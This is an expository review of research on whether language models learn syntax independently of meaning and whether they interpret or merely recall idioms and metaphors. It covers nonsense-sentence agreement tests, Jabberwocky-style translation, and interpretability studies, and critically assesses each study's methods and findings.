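In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of whether networks learn grammar apart from meaning. They trained recurrent networks to predict the next word on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. They collected sentences in which at least three words separate two words that must agree in number. They replaced every content word (noun, verb, adjective and so on) with a random one of the same grammatical form, and kept function words such as "the" and "for". For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". To pass, the network had to give "finds" a higher probability than "find".

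| Accuracy | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original sentences | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Network, nonsense sentences | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Model that counts sequences of up to five words, nonsense sentences | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |

The networks' accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points on nonsense sentences but stayed far above the counting model's. In Italian, where the researchers also tested people, the network was not far behind them. The English result is weaker than it looks, because it comes from only 41 original sentences of two types, and the average loss was small only because accuracy fell on one type and rose on the other. Where a clause separated a subject from its verb, which tests the kind of agreement at issue in "The keys to the cabinet", accuracy fell by 21 points, from 89.6% to 68.7%. Where two verbs in a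 row had to agree, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, apparently because some of the original sentences allowed either form.

Tests on nonsense sentences also fail to rule out some shortcuts. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review, mentions the objection that a network might give every verb the number of the first noun. This rule requires no knowledge of meaning or phrase structure, and it works for many nonsense sentences.

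Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, later tested subject-verb agreement in BERT, which learned by filling in missing words rather than predicting the next one. They generated 10,000 nonsense sentences for each of nine structures. BERT did well when the subject and verb were in the same clause with nothing misleading between them. When a phrase between them contained a noun that differed in number from the subject, as in "The bombings that the tune picks flow", accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing.

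They then replaced one word at a time in real sentences from Wikipedia. Replacing the subject made little difference, but replacing the verb, or a word just before it that belonged to a different clause, often made BERT much less accurate. Subject-verb agreement should not depend on what a neighbouring clause is about, so BERT was relying partly on familiar sequences of words. It also often did better on the Wikipedia sentences, which were in its training text, than on new sentences that made equally good sense.

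Meaning affects people's grammatical judgments too. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, had 270 people choose between sentences like "The admissions sing" and "The admissions sings". They made more mistakes on nonsense than on ordinary sentences, especially when a misleading noun came between the subject and verb. BERT's accuracy fell more, but the structures that were hard for people were mostly hard for BERT too. A generative linguist could attribute the human errors to lapses in using a grammar rather than to the grammar itself. Even so, complete independence from meaning is too strict a standard for a model if people's judgments don't meet it.

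BERT is also a small, old model. The large base models that White and Arase tested lost only about four points when the test sentences used rare words in unfamiliar combinations. Their test differs from Lasri's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that larger models depend less on particular words.

### Looking for grammar inside the model

A model could have separate mechanisms for grammar, or grammar and content could be so mixed that neither works without the other. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, looked for separate mechanisms in six open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Some test sentences followed the rules of English, Italian or Japanese. Others followed invented rules based on counting words, such as putting "doesn't" in fifth place ("a woman reads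 a doesn't chapter"). The models saw ten labelled examples of a rule, then judged whether a new sentence followed it.

For each rule, the researchers found the 1% of the network's units that most influenced the answer. The units for one natural rule overlapped much more with those for other natural rules than with those for counting rules. Switching off the units for natural rules lowered the models' performance most on natural rules. When the researchers replaced the words with nonsense words, the units found using real English still mattered for the same rules.

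This is evidence for machinery that doesn't depend on familiar words, with two reservations. The models' accuracy on the nonsense sentences was closer to chance, so it had less room to fall after the switching-off. And the ungrammatical versions of the natural sentences only swapped the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model can reject that by detecting an article at the end of the sentence, without any knowledge of phrases inside phrases.

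Wang and colleagues found a different kind of separation with their classifier, which judges grammaticality from a model's internal activations. It did this better than sentence probability, but probability did better on pairs in which one sentence was plausible and the other was not. The classifier's scores also correlated only weakly with probability. So the activations contain information about grammaticality that differs from how likely a sentence is, though the classifier detects it imperfectly.

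Larger models may also need grammar less. Small models such as GPT-2 depend on grammatical structure, but *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), a study of how models learn languages with disrupted syntax, reports that models with billions of parameters cope well as long as the content stays coherent. This is compatible with the evidence above, since a large model may be able both to get agreement right in nonsense sentences and to work out the meaning of ungrammatical ones.

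### Translating text that has lost its content words

The most surprising results of this kind come from asking models to recover the content of nonsense text. Readers of Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky* can tell that "mimsy" is an adjective without knowing the word. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) made similar text by replacing words in ordinary texts with invented ones. They used the same invented word each time the original recurred and left punctuation and numerals in place, so "A boy walked into a store" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe". They then asked GPT-5.1, a reasoning model, to translate the result back into English.

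They used 150 passages, 50 each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. They scored each translation by using another OpenAI model to turn it and the original into vectors, then measuring how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.59. Because a vague translation might resemble any text of its genre, they also compared each translation with a random original from the same genre, and the average was 0.43.

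The gap between the two averages is clear, but it is hard to say how good a score of 0.59 is. Lupyan and Yang say that translations scoring between about 0.3 and 0.7 include some that get the gist without the details and others that get some details but miss the gist. One of their examples is a sentence about an old mare grazing in a hillside pasture. Given only that sentence, the model wrote about a woman pacing in a small room, which scored 0.37. Given more of the passage, it wrote about a young person playing near a path. This version still didn't mention a horse, but it scored 0.64, above the average for passages.

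The model might have been recognizing texts from its training data. The only passage it recovered almost perfectly, at 0.99, came from *Great Expectations*. To test this possibility, Lupyan and Yang compared nine pairs of passages on the same topics. One passage in each pair came from a source in OpenAI's training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The published passages scored 0.69 and the essays 0.61, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Nine pairs are too few to show that there is no advantage, and 0.08 is half the gap between the translations and the baseline in the main test. But the essays scored well above that baseline, so the model doesn't need to have seen the exact text.

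A model may still need to have read about the subject. In the best-known example, from an essay whose translation scored 0.92, a man with the invented name "Wourge Phrear-gwurr" moves into an apartment, and the translation calls him Chow. Nothing in English grammar points to that name. The essay is evidently about Wong Kar-wai's *In the Mood for Love*, whose hero is Chow Mo-wan, and the model had almost certainly read descriptions of the film. Testing with an unpublished essay guards against memorized wording, but the model can still use what it has read about the film.

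In a harsher version, Lupyan and Yang replaced every content word with the word BLANK, so the text no longer showed when a word recurred. They expected this to lower the scores, but the average was indistinguishable from that of the standard version. The results varied more, with some passages becoming unrecoverable and others being reconstructed better. One passage on American law began "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro reconstructed this as "In the United States, federal law has precedence over any state government's authority", which is close to the original. Removing auxiliary verbs, prepositions, punctuation, or capitals and numerals reliably lowered the scores.

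### Why structure isn't enough

Grammar alone isn't enough to translate a made-up word. An English speaker can tell from "He lorped it on the molp" that somebody did something to an object and where, but "lorped" could mean "put", "hung" or "found". If the sentence follows "There was nowhere else to leave the car", "lorped" means "parked". Grammar links "it" to the car, but the reader has to know what people do with cars when they can't find a space.

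Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas show the same thing with a sports report published the day they tested it. The nonsense version kept the numbers, including "88" of something "for 884" of something else. Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted these as receptions and yards, and so identified the sport as American football. It filled in real but incorrect team names and translated a later phrase as a one-year deal for $12 million. But it lost the writer's argument that the player was underpaid on the old contract, replacing it with a claim that the player "was put on waivers".

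In another example, someone on Reddit asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon sold next to the sandwich meats is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned the nonsense version of the post into a question about whether MSG is safe, so it had picked up that a shopper was worried about something from a grocery store. When the researchers changed one invented word to "Netherlands", o3 wrote about *rookvlees*, a Dutch smoked beef from the sandwich counter. The grammar was the same in both versions, so the improvement came from what the model had learned from text about Dutch food.

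Lupyan and Yang conclude that a system that can do this can't have "firewalls" between syntax, word meaning and knowledge of the world. The results show that the model uses all three together, but not that it lacks separate knowledge of grammar. To tell that "lorped" is a past-tense verb with "it" as its object, a reader has to analyse the sentence without help from the meaning of "lorped". A generative linguist would expect a grammar to provide that analysis, which other abilities would then use to interpret the sentence.

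People can also get a little meaning from a text whose content words have been replaced with invented ones. In an earlier experiment by De Luca and Lupyan, adults read a children's story of about 600 words altered this way. Afterwards 38% of them picked "an insect" as the meaning of the word that had replaced "cricket", and nobody who hadn't read the story did. Lupyan and Yang think people and models differ in degree, but they say they don't know how much meaning people can get from such texts.

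### What the translations say about learning from text alone

In a footnote, Lupyan and Yang report that base models can't do the task at all, instruction-tuned models without reasoning training do it badly, and only reasoning models succeed. Reasoning models' training goes well beyond text prediction, so their translations can't count as learned from text alone.

They also don't prove that prediction fails to teach what the task requires. The later training consists largely of following instructions and solving problems, which seems unlikely to teach a model which sentence patterns go with court rulings or football contracts. The model more likely learns that from the text. But a base model seems to lack a way to use that knowledge here. A person would work on such a passage like a crossword, guessing a few words, checking them against the others and starting again if they don't fit. Reasoning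 training rewards models for doing that kind of work before they answer. A base model has to write the translation immediately, and it may not even treat the prompt as a request for one.

The comparison is also limited so far. Lupyan and Yang name only one base model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma. It is small compared with the leading systems, so they differ in both size and training. Lupyan and Yang plan to publish the full comparison separately. A fairer test would give a large base model several solved examples first. It could also show the model a nonsense passage followed by either the original or another text of the same genre, and check which one the model gives the higher probability.

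Another limit of base models, according to Lupyan, is that they struggle to write ungrammatical or truly meaningless sentences, though they can write implausible ones such as "A cat barks at the dog". This is probably weak evidence about whether their grammar is separate from meaning, because base models write likely text and people seldom write nonsense on purpose.

The translations show that in English, function words, endings and word order together narrow down the content of a text far more than most people would have guessed. A learner that only reads can therefore draw on more than the content words. As the next experiments show, it can use grammar to infer content and content to infer grammar.

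### How structure and meaning help each other in training

Function words are a good place for a learner to start because there are few of them, they occur often, and each tends to appear with a particular kind of phrase, as "the" does with noun phrases. A learner can track these patterns without knowing what a sentence is about. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, checked for these properties in parsed texts from 186 languages and found them throughout. In the median language, 95% of function words stood at the edge of a phrase, compared with 58% of content words.

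They then trained small GPT-2 models on versions of English Wikipedia with altered function words, and tested them on the standard minimal pairs, altered in the same way. The examples here are invented.

| Function words | "A small dog is happily chasing the old cat" becomes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural English | (no change) | 72.7% |
| Only five, one for each type | The small dog will happily chasing the old cat | 70.9% |
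| Ten invented variants of each | Thi small dog wist happily chasing tho old cat | 69.7% |
| Moved next to the main word of the phrase | Small a dog happily is chasing old the cat | 69.7% |
| Chosen by the next word, whatever the phrase | By small dog in happily chasing at old cat | 67.4% |
| Chosen at random | At small dog by happily chasing will old cat | 67.0% |
| Removed | Small dog happily chasing old cat | 60.7% |

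Breaking the link between function words and kinds of phrase lowered scores more than moving the words or changing how many there are. The difference between five function words and the natural set was too small to be reliable. Removing all function words lowered scores the most by far, but it also leaves less information in the test sentences, so poorer learning may not explain the whole drop. A model that only counted sequences of up to five words scored between 53% and 56% in every version, so the networks were getting something from function words that counting short sequences doesn't provide.

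Content words can also help a learner find structure. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, ask how a learner could choose between the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule when both fit, as in "the dog on the couch barks". A learner that has often seen "dog" with "barks" can guess that the two belong together. After many such guesses, it may notice that the nouns that go with verbs are all in the same position in the phrase, the subject position.

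For this to work, the pairings must be predictable, but not so predictable that the learner just memorizes them. Hobbs and McCoy controlled this with one number, α. The probability of a verb's r-th most common subject is

$$P(r)=\frac{K}{r^{\alpha}}$$

where K makes the probabilities add up to one. They trained small networks on 12,000 artificial sentences in which every noun had the same number, so both rules always gave the right answer. Then they tested sentences like "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts", in which the other nouns are misleading and the verb has never occurred with that subject. The shares in this table follow from the formula, with the 30 subjects that each verb could have in training.

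| α | Share of the verb's most common subject | Picks the subject over misleading nouns | Extends the rule to new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | Poorly | Well |
| 1.4 | 41% | Well | Well |
| 3 | 83% | Well | Poorly |

At an α of about 1.4, the networks got almost everything right. Hobbs and McCoy then measured 2.8 million subject-verb pairs in English speech to children and found that an α of 1.43 fitted them best. They warn against reading much into the match, because the artificial language had only 40 nouns and 40 verbs, and because agreement errors that are unexpected given this result are still made both by children and by networks trained on speech to children. Even so, the word associations that misled BERT in nonsense sentences may be of the same kind as those that help a learner find the rule.

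Sentence structure also helps people learn what words mean. In 1990 the psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed that children learn verbs partly from the sentences they occur in, because many verbs describe things nobody can see. For example, a parent who says "Let's see if Granny's home" may be reaching for the phone. In a 1999 experiment by Gillette and colleagues, adults watched silent videos of mothers playing with their children and guessed the word each mother had said. They got 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. Adults given only the sentence structure around the verb got about half the verbs, and verbs such as "want" and "see", the hardest to guess from the videos, were the easiest.

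Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, tested whether networks learn verbs this way. They trained two kinds of network, one that fills in blanks and one that predicts the next word, on about 10 million words of speech to children. They made two damaged versions of the text:

- **Other content words replaced.** "You can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can eat your one when it's built". The structure around "eat" is intact, but its usual company is gone.
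- **Order shuffled.** The same sentence became "can when cooked eat it's your you supper". The company is intact, but the structure is gone.

The networks then had to fill in the missing verb in an ordinary sentence, or prefer the sentence with the right verb. Both kinds of network did best after training on the original text, worse when words had been replaced, and worst when word order had been shuffled. For nouns, the original text was still best, but replacing words did more harm than shuffling them. This reversal matters because shuffling should have been worse for nouns too if it were simply the more destructive change, or if it just made networks bad at ordinary sentences.

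Shuffling also hurt verbs such as "think" and "want" more than verbs such as "push" and "eat". The next-word network lost 9 points on the first kind and 5 on the second. The Jabberwocky translations show a similar pattern, with "think", "know", "guess" and "want" among the ten words GPT-5.1 recovered best and nouns among the hardest. The researchers also expected verbs to suffer less if noun phrases were kept whole during shuffling, because the number of nouns around a verb is a clue to its meaning, but this made no difference. They also treat the ability to predict a verb as a sign of having learned its meaning, which Bender and Koller, for example, wouldn't accept.

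### When the pattern replaces the meaning

A model that infers a text's topic from its sentence patterns can also be misled by them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a string of words with the same parts of speech in the same order.

To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers took OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and trained them further on 21,606 sentences stating facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a writer works in. Each type of fact had its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was neutral, along the lines of "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", so it gave no hint of the topic. They then tested the models with changed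 wording, using either the fact's own sentence pattern or one from another topic, such as a genre pattern to ask about a country. These are the results for the largest instruction-tuned model, with the researchers' Paris examples to show each change.

| Wording | Illustration | Pattern of the same topic | Pattern of another topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
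| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

The model was as accurate with opposites as with synonyms, so it relied little on the meaning of the words between the names. Its accuracy roughly halved when the pattern came from another topic, even though the names and facts were the same, so it hadn't only memorized pairs such as Paris and France. The base versions behaved in much the same way, so instruction tuning isn't the cause.

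The Paris question is a misleading example of these results. Across the three models, strings of random words got the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time, so the sentence pattern alone rarely triggers it. The pattern can outweigh a sentence's meaning, but only if the sentence remains fluent. The training data was also worded neutrally by design, which made the pattern the main sign of which kind of fact a sentence was about, so it was reasonable for a model to rely on it. The experiment shows how strongly a model can associate a topic with a sentence pattern, but not how often that happens in ordinary text, where the words usually indicate the topic.

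Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they hadn't trained, using a public collection of instructions with a few fixed templates for each task. When they asked models to judge whether a message is positive or negative and swapped in synonyms, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 85% with templates from the task's own domain and 48% with templates from other domains. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%. On a reasoning task, Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 84% to 81%.

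These drops are hard to interpret. The researchers counted a template as belonging to the domain if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, so the other group contains the templates the model had already failed. Some of the drop would appear even if sentence patterns had no influence, because some templates are harder to follow. OLMo 2 is also the only one of these models known to have trained on the collection. The controlled experiment is the stronger evidence. Shaib and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which might notice that a question makes no sense before answering it.

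Training a network on nonsense would come closest to showing whether grammar can be learned without meaning. Researchers could replace each content word in a large body of text with a random word of the same form, choosing a new replacement each time. (A consistent substitution would change nothing, since every word is an arbitrary label to a network that starts from scratch.) If the network learned agreement, questions and islands as well as one trained on the original text, coherent content would be unnecessary for learning syntax. If it did much worse, the associations between words that Hobbs and McCoy describe would be part of how networks learn grammar from text. Existing models could usefully be compared with people on the same nonsense sentences with misleading nouns. If the largest base models lost no more accuracy than people do, their grammar would be as independent of meaning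 as ours.

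## Whether models interpret idioms and metaphors or recall them

People have to memorize idioms, so it is not a flaw in a model that it does too. But a metaphor can be new, and someone who has never come across "This job is a hammer to the knees" still knows at once that the job is unpleasant. A model that only remembers expressions should do badly on new metaphors.

### How a model looks up an idiom

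In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh et al. (2025) looked for where in a network an idiom's meaning is retrieved. They chose 245 English idioms that people also find plausible when taken literally, and worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. They put each idiom into a sentence that breaks off just before a word that would show how the idiom was interpreted, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the model continues with "old" or "sick", it has taken the idiom figuratively, and if it continues with "angry", literally.

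To get lists of such words, they gave a larger model two unambiguous versions, "He would die because he was so" and "He would kick the container because he was so". The 20 words that the first version favoured most over the second became the figurative list, C_f, and the 20 with the opposite preference became the literal list, C_l. A sentence's figurative score F and literal score L are the total probabilities of the words on each list:

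$$F(s)=\sum_{c\in C_f}p(c\mid s)\qquad L(s)=\sum_{c\in C_l}p(c\mid s)$$

Each layer of the network has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each word's vector separately. The researchers disabled one part at a time by replacing its output at the idiom's words with its average output over all the idiom sentences. This removes what is specific to the idiom and leaves the rest of the network running. Disabling attention in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) lowered the figurative score by 0.30 on average and raised the literal score by 0.16. In a hypothetical model with a figurative score of 0.50 and a literal score of 0.20, these changes would give 0.20 and 0.36, so the literal reading would score higher.

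From layer 4 on, disabling either part at the idiom's words changed almost nothing, so the model had finished the lookup by then. In layer 1, the disruption was much smaller for the unambiguous versions than for the idioms, which suggests that this layer does something for idioms that ordinary sentences don't need. Three other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The researchers also did the reverse, copying the output of the early feed-forward parts and of 20 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention part) from the idiom sentence into the literal version. The figurative score rose by 0.17 and the literal score fell by 0.29, while copying randomly chosen parts changed the scores by less than 0.01. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.49 for the figurative score. With a spread that large around an average rise of 0.17,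 the score must have fallen for some idioms, so these parts can't be the whole mechanism for all 245 idioms.

The literal reading doesn't disappear after the lookup. Information about the idiom can reach the end of the sentence directly from the idiom's own words or through the next word, "because", whose vector summarizes what came before. Oh and colleagues tested each route by replacing vectors with those from an unambiguous version. The table shows the largest effect they found in any layer.

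| Vectors replaced | Replacement taken from | Figurative score | Literal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At "because" | "He would die" | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| At "because" | "He would kick the container" | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| At the idiom, with "because" restored | "He would die" | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| At the idiom, with "because" restored | "He would kick the container" | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The largest loss is in the third row, where blocking the literal meaning on the direct route from the idiom's words lowered the literal score by 0.25. Removing the figurative meaning from the same route lowered the figurative score by only 0.10. The direct route therefore carries mostly the literal reading, while the route through "because" favors the figurative one.

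Keeping both readings is useful because the context may call for either. The researchers added a sentence before the idiom, such as "His breath rattled after every step" for the figurative reading or "The vending machine ate his coins" for the literal one. Even after the vending machine sentence, disabling the feed-forward part of layer 1 lowered the figurative score by 0.33, so the model had looked up the figurative meaning, "die," although the context ruled it out. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then corrected the reading. Disabling it after a literal context raised the figurative score and lowered the literal one. The researchers kept only idioms for which the context had moved the model in the right direction, so the experiment explains how the model succeeds but doesn't measure how often.

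Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, traced the lookup in more detail for eight idioms in Gemma 2 2B. He compared "That was a piece of cake" with near-copies such as "That was a slice of cake", measuring the cosine similarity between the vector at the last word of each and the one for "That was easy". By layer 4 the similarity was about 0.6 for the idiom and below 0.45 for the near-copies. One attention head in layer 2 contributed noticeably to six of the eight idioms.

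An attention head decides how much a later word draws on an earlier one by multiplying a "query" vector from the later word by a "key" vector from the earlier word. A higher product means more attention. These are the products in that head for four idioms of the form "He kicked the bucket":

| | kicked | hit | missed | faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| sack | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
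| boat | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

Each noun attends most to its own verb. If the head had a general way of recognizing idiom words, "bucket" would also attend strongly to "missed". Gomes concludes that this head has no universal idiom direction and that each idiom has its own. The head resembles a dictionary, with one lookup procedure and a separate entry for each phrase. An entry can also match related words, since "buckets" and "pail" scored 66 with "kicked" on average, almost as much as "bucket" itself.

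Eight hand-picked idioms are a small sample, but both studies find what one would expect if the model stores idioms. Both also appear to have used base models, so training to predict text seems to be enough for a model to learn to store and recall idioms.

### Idioms that a model has not memorized

If models only recalled idioms, they could not interpret one they hadn't memorized. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, collected 64,660 idioms in six languages and asked four models to pick the right meaning from five options. Two of the wrong options resembled the idiom's wording and two resembled its real meaning. Each model saw every question three times, with the options in a different order, and had to choose correctly each time. Random guessing would achieve this for fewer than one idiom in 100.

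To find out which idioms a model had memorized, they left off the last word and checked whether the model could supply it, as in "every cloud has a silver". These are some of the results:

| Model | Language | Accuracy on idioms it could complete | Accuracy on idioms it couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 93.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | Turkish | 85.9% | 72.4% |
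| Qwen2.5 32B | English | 93.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Chinese | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Turkish | 54.4% | 44.4% |

Every model did better on idioms it could complete, by 4 to 16 points depending on the language, but often got the others right too. Kim and colleagues conclude that models combine memory with reasoning about the words and the context.

However, the completion test measures whether a model knows an idiom's exact wording. A model may know the meaning without it, just as many people could explain a proverb they would misquote. The test was also easier for the models with public weights. Each of these passed if the right word was among its five most likely predictions, while GPT-4o had to produce the word in one of five attempts. This difference may explain why the much less accurate Aya Expanse 32B seemed to have memorized more English idioms (80%) than GPT-4o (67%).

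Other results in the study are better evidence of interpretation. Adding an example sentence improved every model's accuracy, especially in Korean and Turkish. The reasoning model QwQ 32B, built on Qwen2.5, beat ordinary Qwen2.5 in all six languages when it could reason before answering. Telling ordinary Qwen2.5 to think step by step in the idiom's language raised accuracy in Korean and Turkish but lowered it in the other four. If the answers came straight from memory, extra reasoning shouldn't help. But reasoning ability comes largely from later training, so QwQ's gain is weak evidence of what a model learns from text alone.

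Models also did better on idioms whose meaning they rated as easier to infer from the words. For English, GPT-4o gave an average rating of 2.69 out of 5 to the idioms it got right and 2.09 to those it got wrong. It may have worked out some of the meanings from the words. But since the same model gave the ratings and took the test, it may also have rated idioms as easier to infer because it already knew them.

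Knowing what an idiom means is also different from being able to use it. *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on Egyptian Arabic idioms and on Arabic and English proverbs. Accuracy was 14% lower when models had to use an expression appropriately than when they had to understand it. A model can store the definition of "kick the bucket" from text, but to use the phrase appropriately it also has to know not to put it in a letter of condolence. When all the human annotators agreed on what an idiom implies, the best model agreed with them 86% of the time.

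Models were 10% less accurate on the Egyptian idioms than on the Arabic proverbs, and 4% less accurate on the Arabic proverbs than on the English ones. We would expect this order if models learn each expression separately from written text, since far more text is in English than in Egyptian Arabic. However, the idiom set was small, with 325 items.

R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, find a similar gap between recognizing a good translation and producing one in Darija, the Arabic spoken in Morocco. In one task, models chose between a word-for-word translation, such as "There is dough in his belly", and a figurative one, such as "He is an evasive person". Someone who knew no Darija could often pick the right answer by avoiding the strange one. Many tests of figurative language have this weakness, including some that produced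 high scores for metaphor.

### New metaphors

Fig-QA, published by Liu and colleagues in 2022, is a well-known test of whether models understand new metaphors. They paid people to write pairs of rare or creative metaphors with opposite meanings, such as "This job is a field of flowers" and "This job is a hammer to the knees". The model reads one metaphor and chooses between two paraphrases, in this case "The job is easy and nice" and "The job is brutal and difficult". People choose correctly 94.6% of the time. Models in 2022 did worse, though training on Fig-QA examples improved their scores considerably.

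In 2024 Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak reported that GPT-4 had an "emergent ability" to interpret novel literary metaphors. Owers, Simpson and Lewis write in *As Easy as Rocket Science* (2026) that GPT-4 came close to human performance on Fig-QA and also wrote impressive interpretations of new metaphors. A model that only recalled stored meanings couldn't interpret metaphors that really were new, but it is hard to guarantee that they are. Fig-QA includes comparisons as familiar as "bright as the sun", and because it has been public since 2022, later models may have been trained on it.

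Owers and colleagues tested newer models on Fig-QA in two ways. First, they showed the model both paraphrases of a metaphor and asked which was better. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B did about as well as people on the test set, with no statistically significant difference. Then they added "In other words," or a similar phrase after the metaphor and compared the probabilities the model gave to each paraphrase. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B chose correctly only 74% of the time, and 67% without the linking phrase.

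The lower scores may not mean that the model fails to understand the metaphors, because Hu and colleagues' warning about comparing sentences with different messages applies here too. "The job is easy and nice" and "The job is brutal and difficult" have opposite meanings, so the model may assign the wrong one a higher probability just because people write it more often. These Llama models were also instruction-tuned, which can make the probability of a bare sentence harder to interpret. Owers and colleagues reply that in real use nobody gives a model two interpretations to choose from. That is a fair criticism of the first method, but asking the model to explain the metaphor would address it better than comparing probabilities does.

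Some similes reverse the meaning of their adjective. "This is as fun as a bowl of nachos" means that it's fun, but "This is as fun as stubbing your toe" means that it isn't. A model that relied only on the word "fun" would get the second one wrong. In the two-choice test on the larger set of 9,110 sentences, every model except Llama 3.1 405B did significantly worse on the reversing similes. People did equally well on both kinds in the smaller test set.

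Negation alone doesn't explain this, because the models did well on 256 literal sentences that the researchers wrote with the same meanings, such as "This is boring" with the choices "It's fun" and "It's not fun". So most of these models rely partly on the adjective when they interpret a simile, a shallow method that people don't seem to use. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model tested, didn't clearly show this effect, so this may fade as models improve.

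### Whether word overlap explains the scores

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri doubt that good scores on metaphor tests show understanding. They tested seven models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences from five datasets, asking whether the second sentence followed from the first. They then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally, and ran the test again.

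The models usually did worse on the literal versions than on the metaphors, the opposite of what one would expect if metaphors were hard. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the two sentences in a pair. People made four of the five datasets largely by swapping a word or phrase, so the sentences share most of their words, and rewriting one reduces the overlap. The researchers measured the overlap with edit distance, the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or change to turn one sentence into the other. These are the results for the best model, Qwen2.5 72B.

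| Dataset | Accuracy with metaphors | Accuracy with literal versions | Edit distance with metaphors | Edit distance with literal versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |

Accuracy fell most in the two datasets where the distance grew most. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphor does. They attribute the models' apparent ability to understand metaphor to surface features, examples in the prompt and knowledge of language.

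The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Meta4XNLI, the only dataset of naturally written text, has by far the greatest distances, yet the model did better on it than on Fig-QA or FLUTE. Overlap alone also can't supply the answers. In Figurative-NLI, the second sentence differs from the first by about one verb whether or not it follows, because the wrong versions were made by replacing the verb with an antonym, so a model has to know how that verb relates to the metaphor. Overlap makes the question easier by leaving only one difference to judge, as it would for a person.

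The literal versions were also flawed. Command R+ turned "She was Channel's muse for seven years" into "She worked as a model for Channel for seven years". The model then had to say whether "She was Chanel's muse" follows. It correctly answered no for the new sentence, but the researchers marked this wrong because they scored it against the old answer. Other rewritten sentences still contained metaphors. Depending on the dataset, the model got 5% to 12% of the pairs right in the original version but wrong in the rewritten one. If bad rewriting caused many of these errors, it could account for much of the drop. The study shows that these datasets are easy and that a high score on them is weak evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that the understanding is shallow.

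### Word associations and shuffled sentences

A model might interpret metaphors from a word's usual associations, regardless of the sentence. Earlier research found that the word "arm" could lead a model toward an interpretation about war when the context had nothing to do with it. Ye and colleagues tested for this with sentences that each contain one metaphorically used word, such as "appealed" in "The council appealed by case stated". They asked seven models for 20 literal substitutes for the word, once with the whole sentence and once with only the word. They also ran the same test in reverse, asking for metaphorical substitutes for literal words.

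If the two lists had a word in common, the pair scored 100%. Otherwise its score was the highest similarity between any word on one list and any word on the other. The average scores were between 65% and 82%, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that models rely on stable associations between words. Sharing one word out of 20 is easy, though. For "appealed", most people would correctly write "asked" on both lists. Without a human score for comparison, the test can't distinguish a model that ignores context from one that knows what the word normally means. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that high overlap doesn't by itself show that a model ignores the context.

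Unusual metaphors are a better test because the usual associations should mislead the model. On these, more than half of DeepSeek R1's pairs still had a word in common, but its overall scores fell. This would fit a model that pays some attention to context, but also one that is less sure what rare uses mean.

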